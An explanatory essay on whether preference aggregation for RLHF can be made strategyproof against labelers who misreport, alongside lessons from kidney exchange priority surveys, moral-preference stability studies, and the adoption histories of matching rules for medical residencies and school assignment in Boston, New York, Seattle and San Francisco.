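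Suppose seven people in ten prefer the first response to some question. Under simple majority voting, the model always gives that response. If $f_z$ is the average vote instead, the model gives it 70% of the time, which amounts to random dictatorship.

A developer could run this lottery by training a separate adapter for each person and drawing one at random for each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of parameters can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, though the odds on each question may differ.

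### When ordinary RLHF is already truthful

In the same framework, ordinary RLHF with pooled comparisons produces a model with the same impact as one that answers each question by picking a labeler at random and copying that labeler's choice. This holds if the questions in training have the same mix as those in use. If labelers always pick the response they like better, copying a random labeler is one of the strategyproof voting rules.

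Labelers who answer with Bradley–Terry probabilities can gain by exaggerating. A labeler who slightly prefers one response might honestly choose it 60% of the time, but would do better to choose it every time. Many people would call that picking the response they prefer. If every labeler did it, training would approach the strategyproof rule.

This result is consistent with the earlier example, in which labeler 3 gained by ranking W last, because the developer uses the scores differently in the two cases. In the framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model chooses between two responses at the rates the scores predict. Labeler 3 would lose by lying, because the model would choose Z over W more often when those were the options. Labeler 3 gains by lying when the developer optimises the model towards the response with the highest score. RLHF does this to some extent, and more so when the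 penalty for moving away from the original model is weak. So labelers who would compare responses truthfully in this framework may have reason to lie if the developer then optimises the model on the scores.

### What truthfulness would cost on real judgements

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much is lost by using random dictatorship. They used four sets of human judgements from earlier studies, all of them choices between two options.

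| Judgements | Welfare lost | Average majority on a question |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 83% |
| Which language model response is better | 26.0% | 80% |
| Which recipient should get donated food | 31.0% | 76% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% | about 70% |

The loss is measured against the model that would maximise total welfare if everyone reported honestly. It is smaller where people agree more. In the kidney and food judgements, people mostly agreed on whether a feature should count for or against someone but differed over how much. In the other two, many also disagreed on which way a feature should count.

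The kidney data come from people who compared imaginary patients described by five features, including years on the waiting list and years of life the transplant would add. These are moral judgements about allocation, unrelated to the reports that hospitals submit to kidney exchange. In a check on 77 respondents who had each answered about 480 questions, 23% of the comparisons repeated an earlier question, and people changed their answer on 6.9% of the repeats. A labeler who occasionally contradicts themselves is therefore not necessarily being strategic or careless.

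The trolley figure is less reliable than the others. When the researchers predicted choices they had held back, their model was right about 88% of the time for kidneys and 75% for language model responses, but only 60% for trolley problems. Random guesses would be right half the time. Some of the apparent disagreement about trolley problems may come from errors in estimating what each person wants, and those errors would also inflate the estimated loss.

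The paper tested the lottery but not majority voting on each question, which belongs to the same family of strategyproof rules and might involve a smaller loss. It also assumed that the recorded answers were honest, so its figures measure the loss from using a truthful rule but not the harm the rule would prevent.

With the language model data, the lottery, ordinary RLHF and the welfare-maximising model all left some people worse off than a model that chose at random. The researchers therefore also consider a rule that maximises total welfare while limiting how much anyone can lose. This rule protects minorities better, but it gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the limit is a fixed amount, someone who doubles all their reported weights halves the real loss the rule can impose on them.

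### Charging for influence

Other proposals use payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several that adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism to RLHF, so that people pay for the loss their influence causes others. Haoran Sun and colleagues designed payments for fine-tuning a model with several reward models. Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken applied the idea to online advertising.

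These schemes assume that people put a dollar value on how the model behaves and are willing to pay for it. That is plausible for advertisers, who already bid for attention, but not for a labeler who works for a wage and may never use the model. Such a labeler could truthfully report a value of zero for every outcome, pay nothing, and give the developer no information about which response is better.

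### Rewarding accuracy

Other schemes give more influence to labelers with a good record. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider a platform that repeatedly fine-tunes a model with feedback from the same workers. For example, a navigation app might ask drivers which of two responses about traffic on a road is right. In each round, every worker reports a probability that the first response is better, and the platform trains the model on a weighted average of the reports. Later, the platform finds out what was true and adjusts each worker's weight according to their accuracy.

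A simple penalty shows how checking answers can make honesty worthwhile. Suppose a worker loses influence in proportion to the squared error of their report and believes there is a 70% chance of congestion. If they report 0.7, their expected penalty is 0.21. If they report 1 to sway the average, the expected penalty rises to 0.3. Hao and Duan's problem is harder because workers think about their influence over many rounds and the platform doesn't know in advance who is most accurate.

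They measure success by regret, the total shortfall compared with following the most accurate worker from the start. Under their rule, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. If it were exactly the square root, the average shortfall would be 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. They prove that the average shortfall can fail to shrink under the median or a common method of estimating workers' reliability. The median can encourage honesty, but it does not come to favor the most accurate worker over time. The square-root limit also holds for a version of the rule in which only one worker responds in each round. The rule also tolerates some error in the later checks.

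Hao and Duan presented an earlier version of this work at a conference in 2025. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that the labelers in the version they cite want to influence the estimated preferences, whereas real labelers would care about how the finished model behaves. The 2026 paper assumes that workers want long-term influence or payment. This is reasonable for people who earn money on a platform, but a political activist might sacrifice future influence to win on one issue.

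The scheme also needs facts to check reports against. For the traffic example, Hao and Duan suggest California's network of nearly 40,000 road sensors, and note that generic crowdsourcing tasks have nothing similar. Like blood tests in kidney exchange, such checks work only for facts, so they can't settle whether a chatbot should give its opinion on abortion. Researchers have also studied peer prediction, which scores people's reports against one another when the truth is unknown. A crude version that rewarded agreement would give people with unusual views a reason to hide them.

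### Whether labelers want to steer the model

Truthful rules are worth their drawbacks only if people would otherwise lie, and there is little direct evidence that labelers do. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that labelers might misreport to promote their own views, but give no case of it. Hao and Duan give two real examples of misreporting. Weather forecasters may overstate the chance of rain, which is known as "wet bias", and a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers give false answers to screening questions, such as those about their experience or the devices they own, to get better-paid tasks. Lying for better pay doesn't show that these workers care how a model behaves.

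Most paid labelers probably care more about their pay and their time than about the finished model, so they may click through comparisons without reading them. A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent this, because someone who doesn't care about the result loses nothing by answering at random, even if honesty is the best strategy for everyone who does care. According to *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), companies can monitor hired annotators, for instance by mixing in questions with known answers or repeating some questions.

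Ordinary users are harder to monitor. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Users know their own requests best, but nobody pays them to answer carefully, and the company can't choose what they ask. Cai and Li propose drawing the two responses from models of different quality. They assume that a user chooses the stronger model's response with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

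where $p$ is the share of people who would prefer that response and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicks to 1 for full attention. Suppose that people prefer the stronger model's responses 70% of the time on average. A user who chooses them in 70 of 100 comparisons looks fully attentive, while one who chooses them in 52 has an implied attentiveness of only 0.1. The method combines such records across users to estimate how attentive each one is, and the developer trains only on the attentive users' answers. In Cai and Li's tests, this filtering improved the trained model.

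The filter would do little to stop manipulation, because someone could answer carefully on most topics, misreport on the one they cared about, and still look attentive. The filter may also remove sincere people with unusual tastes. A user who prefers the weaker model's style, and picks it 60% of the time, would look as if they were clicking at random.

Organised groups are the more serious concern. Their members care about the result, and even a small bloc can decide a close question. Companies choose whom they hire as labelers but let almost anyone become a user, so groups could more easily gain influence through users' feedback. The proofs discussed in this section offer limited protection against groups, since they rule out or limit only the gains of one person acting alone. Under random dictatorship, for example, a group that opened many accounts would have a better chance of having one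 of them drawn.

Developers could also measure how much people would gain by lying before deciding whether to guard against it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review work on auctions in which researchers train a neural network to set the rules. During training, they search for each bidder's most profitable lie and penalise the network for the bidder's gain. The search can miss the best lie, so rules that seem truthful in training may turn out to be manipulable under a harder search. A similar test of a feedback pipeline could therefore find weaknesses but couldn't rule them out. An and Du still count incentive guarantees and strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

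None of these papers names an AI laboratory that uses a rule chosen because it is strategyproof. The practices that Halpern and colleagues describe are pooled comparisons and majority-vote labels. Laboratories don't publish every detail of how they train their models, so one may have chosen a rule for its strategyproofness without saying so. But no known deployment is comparable to deferred acceptance in New York or the residency match, so there is no record of how labelers behave under a truthful rule when a real model depends on their answers.

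## Public judgements about who should receive a kidney

Researchers have already asked people to compare imaginary patients and used the answers to set priorities for a market-design algorithm that chooses transplants in a kidney exchange.

The software that runs an exchange often finds several solutions with the same number of transplants. Suppose a patient with type A blood has a type B donor, and two patients with type B blood each have a type A donor. The type A patient can swap with either type B patient, and the other has to wait. A standard program picks between them arbitrarily, depending on details of how it searches. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used the public's judgements to make this choice instead.

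### From survey answers to weights

The researchers first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often, with 80 people for considering it and 10 against, but the instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably inflated its count. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 for and 5 against, and general health had 44 for and 9 against. Only 18 people were for considering whether a patient has dependents, and 9 for considering criminal record.

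The researchers kept the top three attributes and gave each two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values make eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs. Another 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, producing 8,092 choices. They took seven minutes on average and earned a dollar each.

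To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model. If profile $i$ has weight $p_i$, the model predicts that

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

Only the ratios between weights matter, so the top profile gets a weight of 1.

| Patient | Comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
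| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The top weight is more than four times the next one, but this doesn't mean people thought that patient's life was worth four times as much. It means they rarely chose anyone else. The survey also never asked whether saving two patients of one kind would be better than saving three of another. For these reasons, the researchers used the weights only to break ties. The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, $Q$. It then solves the problem again with a new objective and one extra condition:

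$$\max \sum_{j,k} w_j\,x_{jk}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{j,k}x_{jk}\ge Q$$

As before, $x_{jk}=1$ if donor $k$ gives to patient $j$, but $w_j$ is now the weight of patient $j$'s profile. The usual limits on exchanges apply.

### What the weights did in simulations

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, assuming that half of the proposed matches would fall through. The software matched about 62% of pairs with or without the weights. Without them, it matched every profile at about that rate. With them, patients with the three highest-ranked profiles got kidneys substantially more often, and those with the three lowest got them substantially less often. Patients at the top of the ranking were then nearly twice as likely to be matched as those at the bottom.

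Almost all of this effect was on pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, which are the hardest to match. The software matched other pairs at similarly high rates under both versions, so those patients' age and drinking hardly mattered.

The results also barely changed when the researchers replaced the weights with evenly spaced numbers between 0.993 and 1, in the same order, so the survey had in effect given the software a ranking of patients.

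### How close this is to RLHF

If each weight is written as $p_i=e^{r_i}$, the formula above becomes the one used to train a reward model on labelers' comparisons. The survey therefore produced a small reward model, which scored eight kinds of patient rather than any possible response, and the matching software then optimised for those scores.

Optimisation exaggerates majorities here, as it can in RLHF. The weights imply that about 60% of people would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker when both have cancer in remission. If two solutions differ only in which of these patients gets a kidney, the software always picks the one that gives it to the younger patient.

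The kidney problem is easier than RLHF in two ways. The respondents compared every pair of profiles, so the software never had to predict their judgement of an unfamiliar one, whereas a reward model constantly makes such predictions. The rule about ties also strictly limits the effect of the weights, whereas in RLHF a high enough score can outweigh the penalty for straying from the original model.

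No exchange appears to have adopted the weights. Freedman and colleagues presented their study as a proof of concept and didn't recommend using its results directly. They wanted a real exchange to consult patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff, and to consider more than two ages.

Committees have set the priorities in the American national program. A policy document from the OPTN (2019), which makes the country's transplant rules, gives every possible match 100 points plus extra points for particular circumstances. According to UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated*, a kidney committee and a working group proposed one revision of these points, and the board approved it. The program's software maximises total points, so the committee's priorities, unlike the survey weights, could in principle outweigh an additional transplant.

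### What a forced choice hides

Later studies give reasons not to take such answers at face value. Most of this criticism comes from people close to the original work. Vincent Conitzer, who co-wrote the Freedman paper and led the position paper on social choice and AI, also co-wrote the four follow-up studies described here.

Freedman's respondents had to choose one of the two patients. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 similar questions and let one group answer "flip a coin" instead of choosing a patient.

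| Group | People | Chose the more popular patient | Chose the less popular patient | Flipped a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 62 | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose | 60 | 751 | 149 | – |

When people had to choose, the more popular patients got 83% of the votes. Predicting this figure from the group that could flip a coin gives 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if the flips are ignored. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient when they had to choose. A coin flip therefore didn't mean that people saw no difference between the patients.

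Choosing to flip a coin may mean that the difference between two patients seems too small to decide who gets a kidney. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly favour the one who drinks less, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A forced-choice survey would record near-unanimous support for a priority that most people don't want to apply.

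In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues had each person make 40 comparisons and tested several explanations for the coin flips. Of the 106 people who flipped at least once, 29 best fitted a model in which people flip when the patients seem too similar. Another 22 best fitted a model in which people flip when both patients seem deserving. The standard choice model fitted best for only five. Because the best model differed from person to person, no single correction for indecision would suit everyone.

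### Different answers on different days

People also change their minds about who should receive a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people 60 comparisons between patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes in a different order. The 52 people analysed in the main study departed from their usual answer less than 1% of the time on the three repeated comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three that divided them. Only five people never changed their answer to any repeated comparison.

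Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. They took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one comparison. A pop-up window also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They changed their answers most when their other choices suggested that they saw the two patients as nearly equal. This makes their priorities harder to learn, because close cases reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

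Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions. For two sessions with the same person, the predictions matched on 79.6% of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the 73.4% for two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the limited data, since even an artificial respondent who always followed the same rule reached only 88.6%.

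*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, and they did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. Their choices alone don't show whether they had worked out what mattered to them or were tired and looking for a shortcut. A developer should prefer the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second.

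### Reasoning that simple models miss

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about their reasoning as they compared patients. Ten of them used thresholds or similar rules. One considered only whether a patient had any dependents, because they thought the suffering was enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Others counted dependents only if they were young, or considered time on the waiting list only once it approached five years.

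Many studies model these judgements as weighted sums of attributes, like those in the previous section. In such a model, a second dependent always adds as much to a patient's score as the first, which misrepresents anyone who cares only whether the patient has dependents. Freedman and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating a separate weight for each profile. That is practical for eight profiles but not for the thousands that a realistic set of attributes would produce.

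Four of the 20 participants changed their opinion during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients.

A simple model can predict people's answers well even if it misses their reasoning. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, fitted weighted sums to the answers of 26 people. For the 13 who had also explained their choices in words, these sums predicted 82% of a further set of answers. Language models given the explanations predicted 79% at best. The sample was small, and the questions were about the results of a whole system for allocating hearts, so simple models might do worse on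 choices between individual patients.

### Wanting something for yourself and judging for others

A strategyproof mechanism couldn't solve any of these problems, because it only removes the reward for lying. Freedman's respondents had no such reward, since they weren't waiting for a kidney and received a dollar whatever they answered. Like labelers who don't care how a model turns out, they also had no selfish reason to think hard.

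Parents who rank schools, by contrast, report what they want for their own child, and the child then attends the school. If they haven't looked into the schools properly, their own family bears the consequences. They may be wrong about how good a school is, but no official is better placed to know what the family wants.

Someone who chooses the younger of two strangers to receive a kidney is making a judgement about what is right. Other people can dispute that judgement, and new facts can change it. For example, a person might rank patients with skin cancer in remission low because they wrongly believe the cancer usually returns. It would be strange for a school district to ask parents to justify preferring a school with a good orchestra, but reasonable for a hospital to ask people why a patient's drinking should count against the patient.

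The definition of strategyproofness also assumes that each person has a true preference to report. A respondent who would rather flip a coin, or who would answer differently next week, may not have one. Parents can be undecided too, but a school match needs only one list by a deadline, whereas Freedman's method uses answers given in a few minutes to guide how it breaks all later ties.

People could again have reason to answer strategically if a survey set policy. Those who strongly believed that age shouldn't count might choose the older patient every time, to offset other people's answers. A 70-year-old on the waiting list would have an even more obvious interest in the result. Surveying people with nothing at stake makes strategic answers less likely, but it leaves out those whom the decision affects most. AI developers face the same tradeoff when they choose between hired labelers and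 users.

### Whether the public should break the ties

The best defence of Freedman's method is that the weights never reduce the number of transplants in any round of matching. The algorithm has to break ties somehow, and using a considered public judgement seems better than leaving the result to arbitrary details of the code.

In the simulations, tie-breaking alone nearly doubled some patients' chances relative to others', and the patients who lost out were mostly those who were already hard to match. Breaking ties by an accident of programming also had an advantage, because it gave all eight profiles about the same chance. That is close to the coin flip that many of McElfresh's respondents chose when they could. A survey that offered this option might have supported leaving some ties to chance.

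Critics can also object that lay people lack the medical knowledge to make these decisions. The objection is sound about facts. Respondents had to weigh skin cancer in remission without knowing the prognosis, and Freedman and colleagues agree that whoever sets real priorities should have expert advice. But they add that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for deciding how much a patient's small children should count. Kidney specialists may agree, since in research that Keswani and colleagues summarise, they preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers. Keswani and colleagues also cite research in which ethicists, health professionals and the public favoured different allocation policies, so the answer can depend on who is asked.

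Public judgements had a part in the scoring system now used to allocate lungs in the United States, although a committee made the final decisions. From August to October 2020, the OPTN invited anyone to compare two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which should matter more. The lung committee would use the results to inform the new rules, according to OPTN (2020) minutes.

Zilberstein and colleagues think such exercises put the wrong question to people. Whether blood type should count for more than distance depends on how each would affect deaths and survival, which most people can't work out. In their heart study, they instead asked people to compare the results of whole systems, such as years of life gained per donor and survival on the waiting list. Respondents put 37% of the weight on years of life gained and 28% on survival while waiting, and software then searched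 for a policy that served those priorities. This approach lets respondents set the priorities while specialists make the medical predictions. But the 26 respondents came from academic communities, so the study does more to address people's lack of medical knowledge than to give patients a say.

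## How support was won, and whether AI developers could win it

Conitzer and colleagues hope that social choice will win broader support for AI systems. In market design, getting the people in charge to adopt a rule has been separate from getting the people it affects to accept it. New York's education department took about five months to choose deferred acceptance. Some medical residents and their allies have fought the residency match on and off since 2002.

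### Commissioned and aspiring designers

In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez distinguishes commissioned from aspiring designers. A commissioned designer works for officials who already want a change, often because they face a crisis. An aspiring designer is an outsider who must first convince officials that their system has a problem, even if they would rather keep the system.

| System | How the economists got involved | What was visibly wrong | Decision |
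|---|---|---|---|
| Residency match | The match commissioned Roth in 1995 | Applicants suspected that the algorithm favoured hospitals | May 1997 |
| New York high schools | Officials contacted Roth in May 2003 | About 30% of students got a school they hadn't listed | October 2003 |
| New England kidney exchange | They sent a paper to surgeons in 2003 | Hospitals had managed five swaps in four years | September 2004 |
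| Boston schools | Sönmez wrote to the superintendent in 2003 | Very little, until researchers studied the lists | July 2005 |

New York needed almost no persuasion, because its officials already wanted to adapt the residency match and Roth only had to confirm their choice.

The residency match's organisers also commissioned its redesign, but in response to a crisis of trust. As matching theory became better known, some doctors learned that the algorithm favoured hospitals. Williams complained in 1995 that the organisers had known this since at least 1976 without telling applicants, and had misled them about whether it was always best to rank hospitals honestly. The American Medical Student Association and the consumer group Public Citizen pressed for a change. Peranson, whose company ran the software, and a colleague replied that it probably made little difference whether hospitals or applicants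 proposed in the algorithm.

Later experiments showed that Peranson was right, but the board adopted an algorithm based on applicants' proposals anyway. Roth travelled to present the results to residency directors' organisations. The directors raised few objections once they saw how few matches would change, though many people had expected a bitter dispute. The redesign restored applicants' confidence with almost no harm to hospitals. Disputes about AI will often be harder to settle, because moving a shared model towards one group's view of, say, political neutrality moves it away from another's.

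### Persuading Boston

Sönmez had already failed once as an outsider, when he tried in the 1990s to persuade the Turkish authorities to replace the rule that assigned students to universities. The rule had theoretical flaws, but on the 1997 data it produced the same result as deferred acceptance, and he had no evidence that students were gaming it. He then looked for a rule whose faults would be easier to demonstrate, and chose Boston's school assignment rule.

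In 2003, the *Boston Globe* ran a story about Sönmez's research with Abdulkadiroğlu and quoted parents who were frustrated with the system. Sönmez emailed the story and four research papers to the superintendent. Officials were upset about the publicity and said they had no money for consultants, so he offered to work for free. They invited the economists to a meeting that October.

By the end of the meeting, the officials accepted that the rule probably distorted families' lists. This mattered because they used the lists to judge which schools were popular. They still wanted proof from their own records, and the economists supplied it by analysing overdemanded schools. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also ran the possible replacements on the existing lists and found that assignments would not change much, so the district would risk little by switching even if families took years to stop strategising.

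The most persuasive argument was about equal access. At a public hearing in June 2005, a father who had been through the process 12 times with four children said he had taken dozens of calls from other parents and had to tell them not to put their first choice first. The advice made them angry, he said, but parents who never received it fared worse. Staff also liked being able to give every family the same simple, correct advice. In July, the School Committee voted to replace the Boston mechanism.

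Strategyproofness explains why the old rule was replaced, but not why its successor was chosen over top trading cycles, which is also strategyproof. A task force of community members had recommended top trading cycles in 2004. Under that rule, if your child has priority at the school my child wants, and mine has priority at the school yours wants, the two can trade priorities. Both families gain, but a third child may lose a seat to someone with lower priority at that school.

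The economists asked the School Committee whether anyone would mind if families traded their priorities at schools. At first it seemed that nobody would, but opinion shifted as more people joined the discussion. The superintendent pointed out that sibling priority exists so that siblings can attend the same school, and that it made little sense to let a family trade it for a seat elsewhere. Staff also worried that families would still think they could gain by strategising, and would distrust trades they couldn't see. Boston therefore chose a somewhat less efficient rule whose results it could more easily defend to disappointed parents.

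Officials elsewhere reached similar conclusions without economists' help. In 2007 England banned a family of rules that includes the Boston mechanism, after the education secretary complained that they forced parents to play an "admissions game". In 2009 Chicago's school officials noticed that selective high schools were rejecting high-scoring applicants because of how those applicants had ranked the schools. The officials asked families to submit new lists under a version of deferred acceptance, although the admissions round had already begun.

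But the argument hasn't been accepted everywhere. According to figures in *Minimalist Market Design*, at least some districts in 50 countries used the Boston mechanism for primary schools in 2024, compared with 17 countries for deferred acceptance.

### Surgeons as partners

Roth recalls that when the economists sent their first paper on kidney exchange to transplant surgeons, only Francis Delmonico replied. New England's 14 transplant centres had been trying to arrange exchanges since 2001 but had no shared database of willing donors, so Delmonico already knew that the existing programme was not working well.

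The economists simplified their design to get his support. He limited each exchange to two pairs partly because of hospital timetables. Each hospital usually did living-donor transplants on a fixed day of the week, so two hospitals that wanted to operate at the same time often had to move other surgeons' operations.

Delmonico's colleagues disliked the word "exchange" because it suggested a market in organs, and many doctors now say "kidney paired donation" instead. Congress also avoided the word in 2007, when both houses voted unanimously to confirm that "paired donation" did not break the law against buying organs.

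Kidney exchange had visible results, growing from 0.7% of New England's living-donor kidney transplants in 2001 to 2004 to 16.4% in 2019 to 2022. But the surgeons who helped found a platform could not commit every hospital to it, and many hospitals across the country kept matching their easiest patients themselves.

### The legal fight over the residency match

In 2002 a group of residents sued the match, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) and other medical institutions in an antitrust case, *Jung v. AAMC*. They argued that the match helped hospitals hold down residents' pay. In 2004 Congress added a provision to a pension law stating that taking part in a residency match is not an illegal conspiracy. The provision also stops plaintiffs in antitrust cases from using participation as evidence of one. The court dismissed the case later that year.

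The dispute returned on March 14, 2025, when a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee (2025) wrote to the match's organisers, concerned that the antitrust exemption might reduce competition and harm applicants and patients. At a hearing that May, some witnesses said that the match restricts residents' pay and mobility, while others warned of disorder if it ended (Perleoni, *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*, published by the AAMC).

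The organisers did not testify. In an open letter that December, NRMP (2025) replied that the match does not set salaries or the number of posts, and does not stop residents from changing programs later. It attributed low pay to how the government funds training and to the surplus of applicants. It also said the exemption is narrow and does not let hospitals fix pay. NRMP urged doctors and medical schools to lobby Congress in the match's defence.

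*Medical Mis-Match* (March 2026), an interim report by House Judiciary Committee staff, rejected this defence. Drawing on 1,580 documents and interviews with two doctors, it called the match a monopoly and said Congress could help restore competition by repealing the exemption. The College Investor, a personal finance site, reports that a bill to repeal it, the Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act, has been reintroduced.

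The staff put most weight on pay. Residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, while physicians earned $374,000. Physicians have finished their training and can work unsupervised, so comparing their pay with residents' is a poor way to judge the match. The median for nurse practitioners, $132,050, is a fairer comparison, but new doctors need a residency to get a licence, which would weaken their bargaining position under any hiring system. The staff also found that more than 95% of hospitals pay all their new residents the same starting salary, whatever their specialty or qualifications.

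In theory, a match could lower pay. *Matching and Price Competition*, by Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin (2006), models hospitals that must each set one salary before they know which doctor they will get. Such a hospital gains less from a generous offer than one that can raise its offer to a particular candidate. But when Muriel Niederle and Roth compared medical fellowships in 2003, they found no difference in pay between specialties that used a match and those that didn't. Roth had designed the match's algorithm, so he was not a neutral observer, but the comparison is more informative than the pay gap between residents and physicians. The case that the match itself causes low pay seems weak to me.

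The complaint about choice is stronger. Programs that take part in the match must fill all their posts through it or another national match, and applicants who refuse their assigned post can be barred from future matches for one to three years, or permanently. In the 1950s, over 95% of students and hospitals joined even though they could have stayed out, which was good evidence of support. Today's high participation is much weaker evidence, because an applicant who dislikes the match has few other ways to become a doctor.

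Two newer lawsuits concern the stage before applicants submit their rankings, not the algorithm. Roth (2026) describes both in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*. In one, the software company Thalamus is suing a rival application service and a doctor who helped to launch it. In the other, a proposed class action according to Law360's *AAMC Gouges Med Residency Applicants, Antitrust Suit Says*, a doctor who paid $1,691 to send 81 applications accuses the AAMC of overcharging through its dominant application service.

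### School systems that lost families' trust

San Francisco's school board voted in 2018 to replace its assignment system, which also used a matching algorithm. Samantha Robertson, Tonya Nguyen and Niloufar Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, studied the system's documents and interviewed parents to find out why it had disappointed people. Its designers wanted it to be transparent and fair, but they assumed that families could research many schools, form a complete ranking and then attend whichever school they were assigned. Families with less time, money or information found this harder, and the system did not produce the equity the district had hoped for.

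In 2020 the board approved a plan that divided the city into zones to promote diversity, predictability and proximity. Strategyproofness guarantees none of these. It gives parents no reason to rank schools dishonestly, but they may still not know until spring whether their child will have to cross the city to get to school.

In New York, parents campaigned to see the lottery numbers that broke ties between applicants, as the computer scientist Amélie Marian describes in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (2023). The city told families little about the numbers, and some of what it said was wrong. Marian collected admission results from families and used them to work out what the numbers meant. She found that many students had wasted places on their lists by ranking schools they had almost no chance of getting into.

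Seattle's system was even more obscure. The district switched from the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance in 1999, after two board members who knew about the residency match suggested it, but it hardly publicised the change. When the board's president tried to explain the rule in a court deposition in 2001, he or she got part of it wrong and acknowledged that the answer might be unclear.

Six years later Chris MacGregor, a parent and software engineer, received contradictory advice from school officials about how to rank schools. After three weeks of negotiation, the district let MacGregor read the source code, which showed that parents could safely rank schools honestly. Even the economists who studied school choice had thought that Seattle still used the Boston mechanism.

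In 2009 Seattle's board proposed going back to the old rule. Families objected, but the district made the change for the 2011–12 school year. The only plausible explanation that Pathak and Sönmez heard from committee members was cost, because children travelled further when their parents could safely rank distant schools. Seattle had a strategyproof rule for more than ten years, but for much of that time many families had no way of knowing that they could trust it.

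### Who decides what is fair

The economist Zoë Hitzig (2020), in *The Normative Gap*, raises a more fundamental objection to these reforms. Designers have to interpret a policy to turn it into mathematics, and the interpretation they build into the rule may differ from what officials intended. They can then settle a question of justice through a modelling assumption that nobody debated.

Boston, for example, gave children who lived near a school priority for half of its seats. The algorithm treated each school as two smaller ones and assumed that students applied to the neighbourhood half first. Suppose a school has four seats, two with neighbourhood priority, and six children apply. Their lottery order is Near 1, Far 1, Near 2, Far 2, Near 3, Far 3.

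| Rule | Neighbourhood seats | Open seats |
|---|---|---|
| Fill neighbourhood seats first | Near 1, Near 2 | Far 1, Far 2 |
| Fill open seats first | Near 2, Near 3 | Near 1, Far 1 |
| No neighbourhood priority | – | Near 1, Far 1, Near 2, Far 2 |

Filling the neighbourhood seats first admits the same four children as having no neighbourhood priority. The local children with the best lottery numbers use up the reserved seats, although they could have won open ones. According to *Minimalist Market Design*, neighbourhood priority in Boston was eliminated in practice from 2005 to 2013, when the city began to phase it out openly. Such an effect is easy to miss. In an online experiment by Pathak and colleagues, about 40% of participants thought that the order of filling seats made no difference.

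Sönmez answers that designers should take their aims from the institution instead of supplying their own. They should find out what officials and other stakeholders want, identify what prevents the existing system from achieving it, and change only that. If just one rule meets all the aims, the designer cannot impose a different view of justice. If several do, the designer should describe a representative range of them and leave the choice to policymakers. The debate over top trading cycles in Boston came close to this, because the economists explained the trade-off and the district made the decision.

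This answer works only for choices that someone has noticed. Boston's officials wanted an even split between neighbourhood and open seats, and the algorithm applied that split exactly. Neither side seems to have realised in 2005 that the order in which seats were filled was also a policy choice.

Sönmez also counts an aim as legitimate only if someone is willing to state it in public. He therefore rejects the wish of some Boston parents to keep their advantage over less informed families, and Seattle's apparent wish to save money on buses. But a designer who sets aside some stakeholders' aims is still judging whose wishes count.

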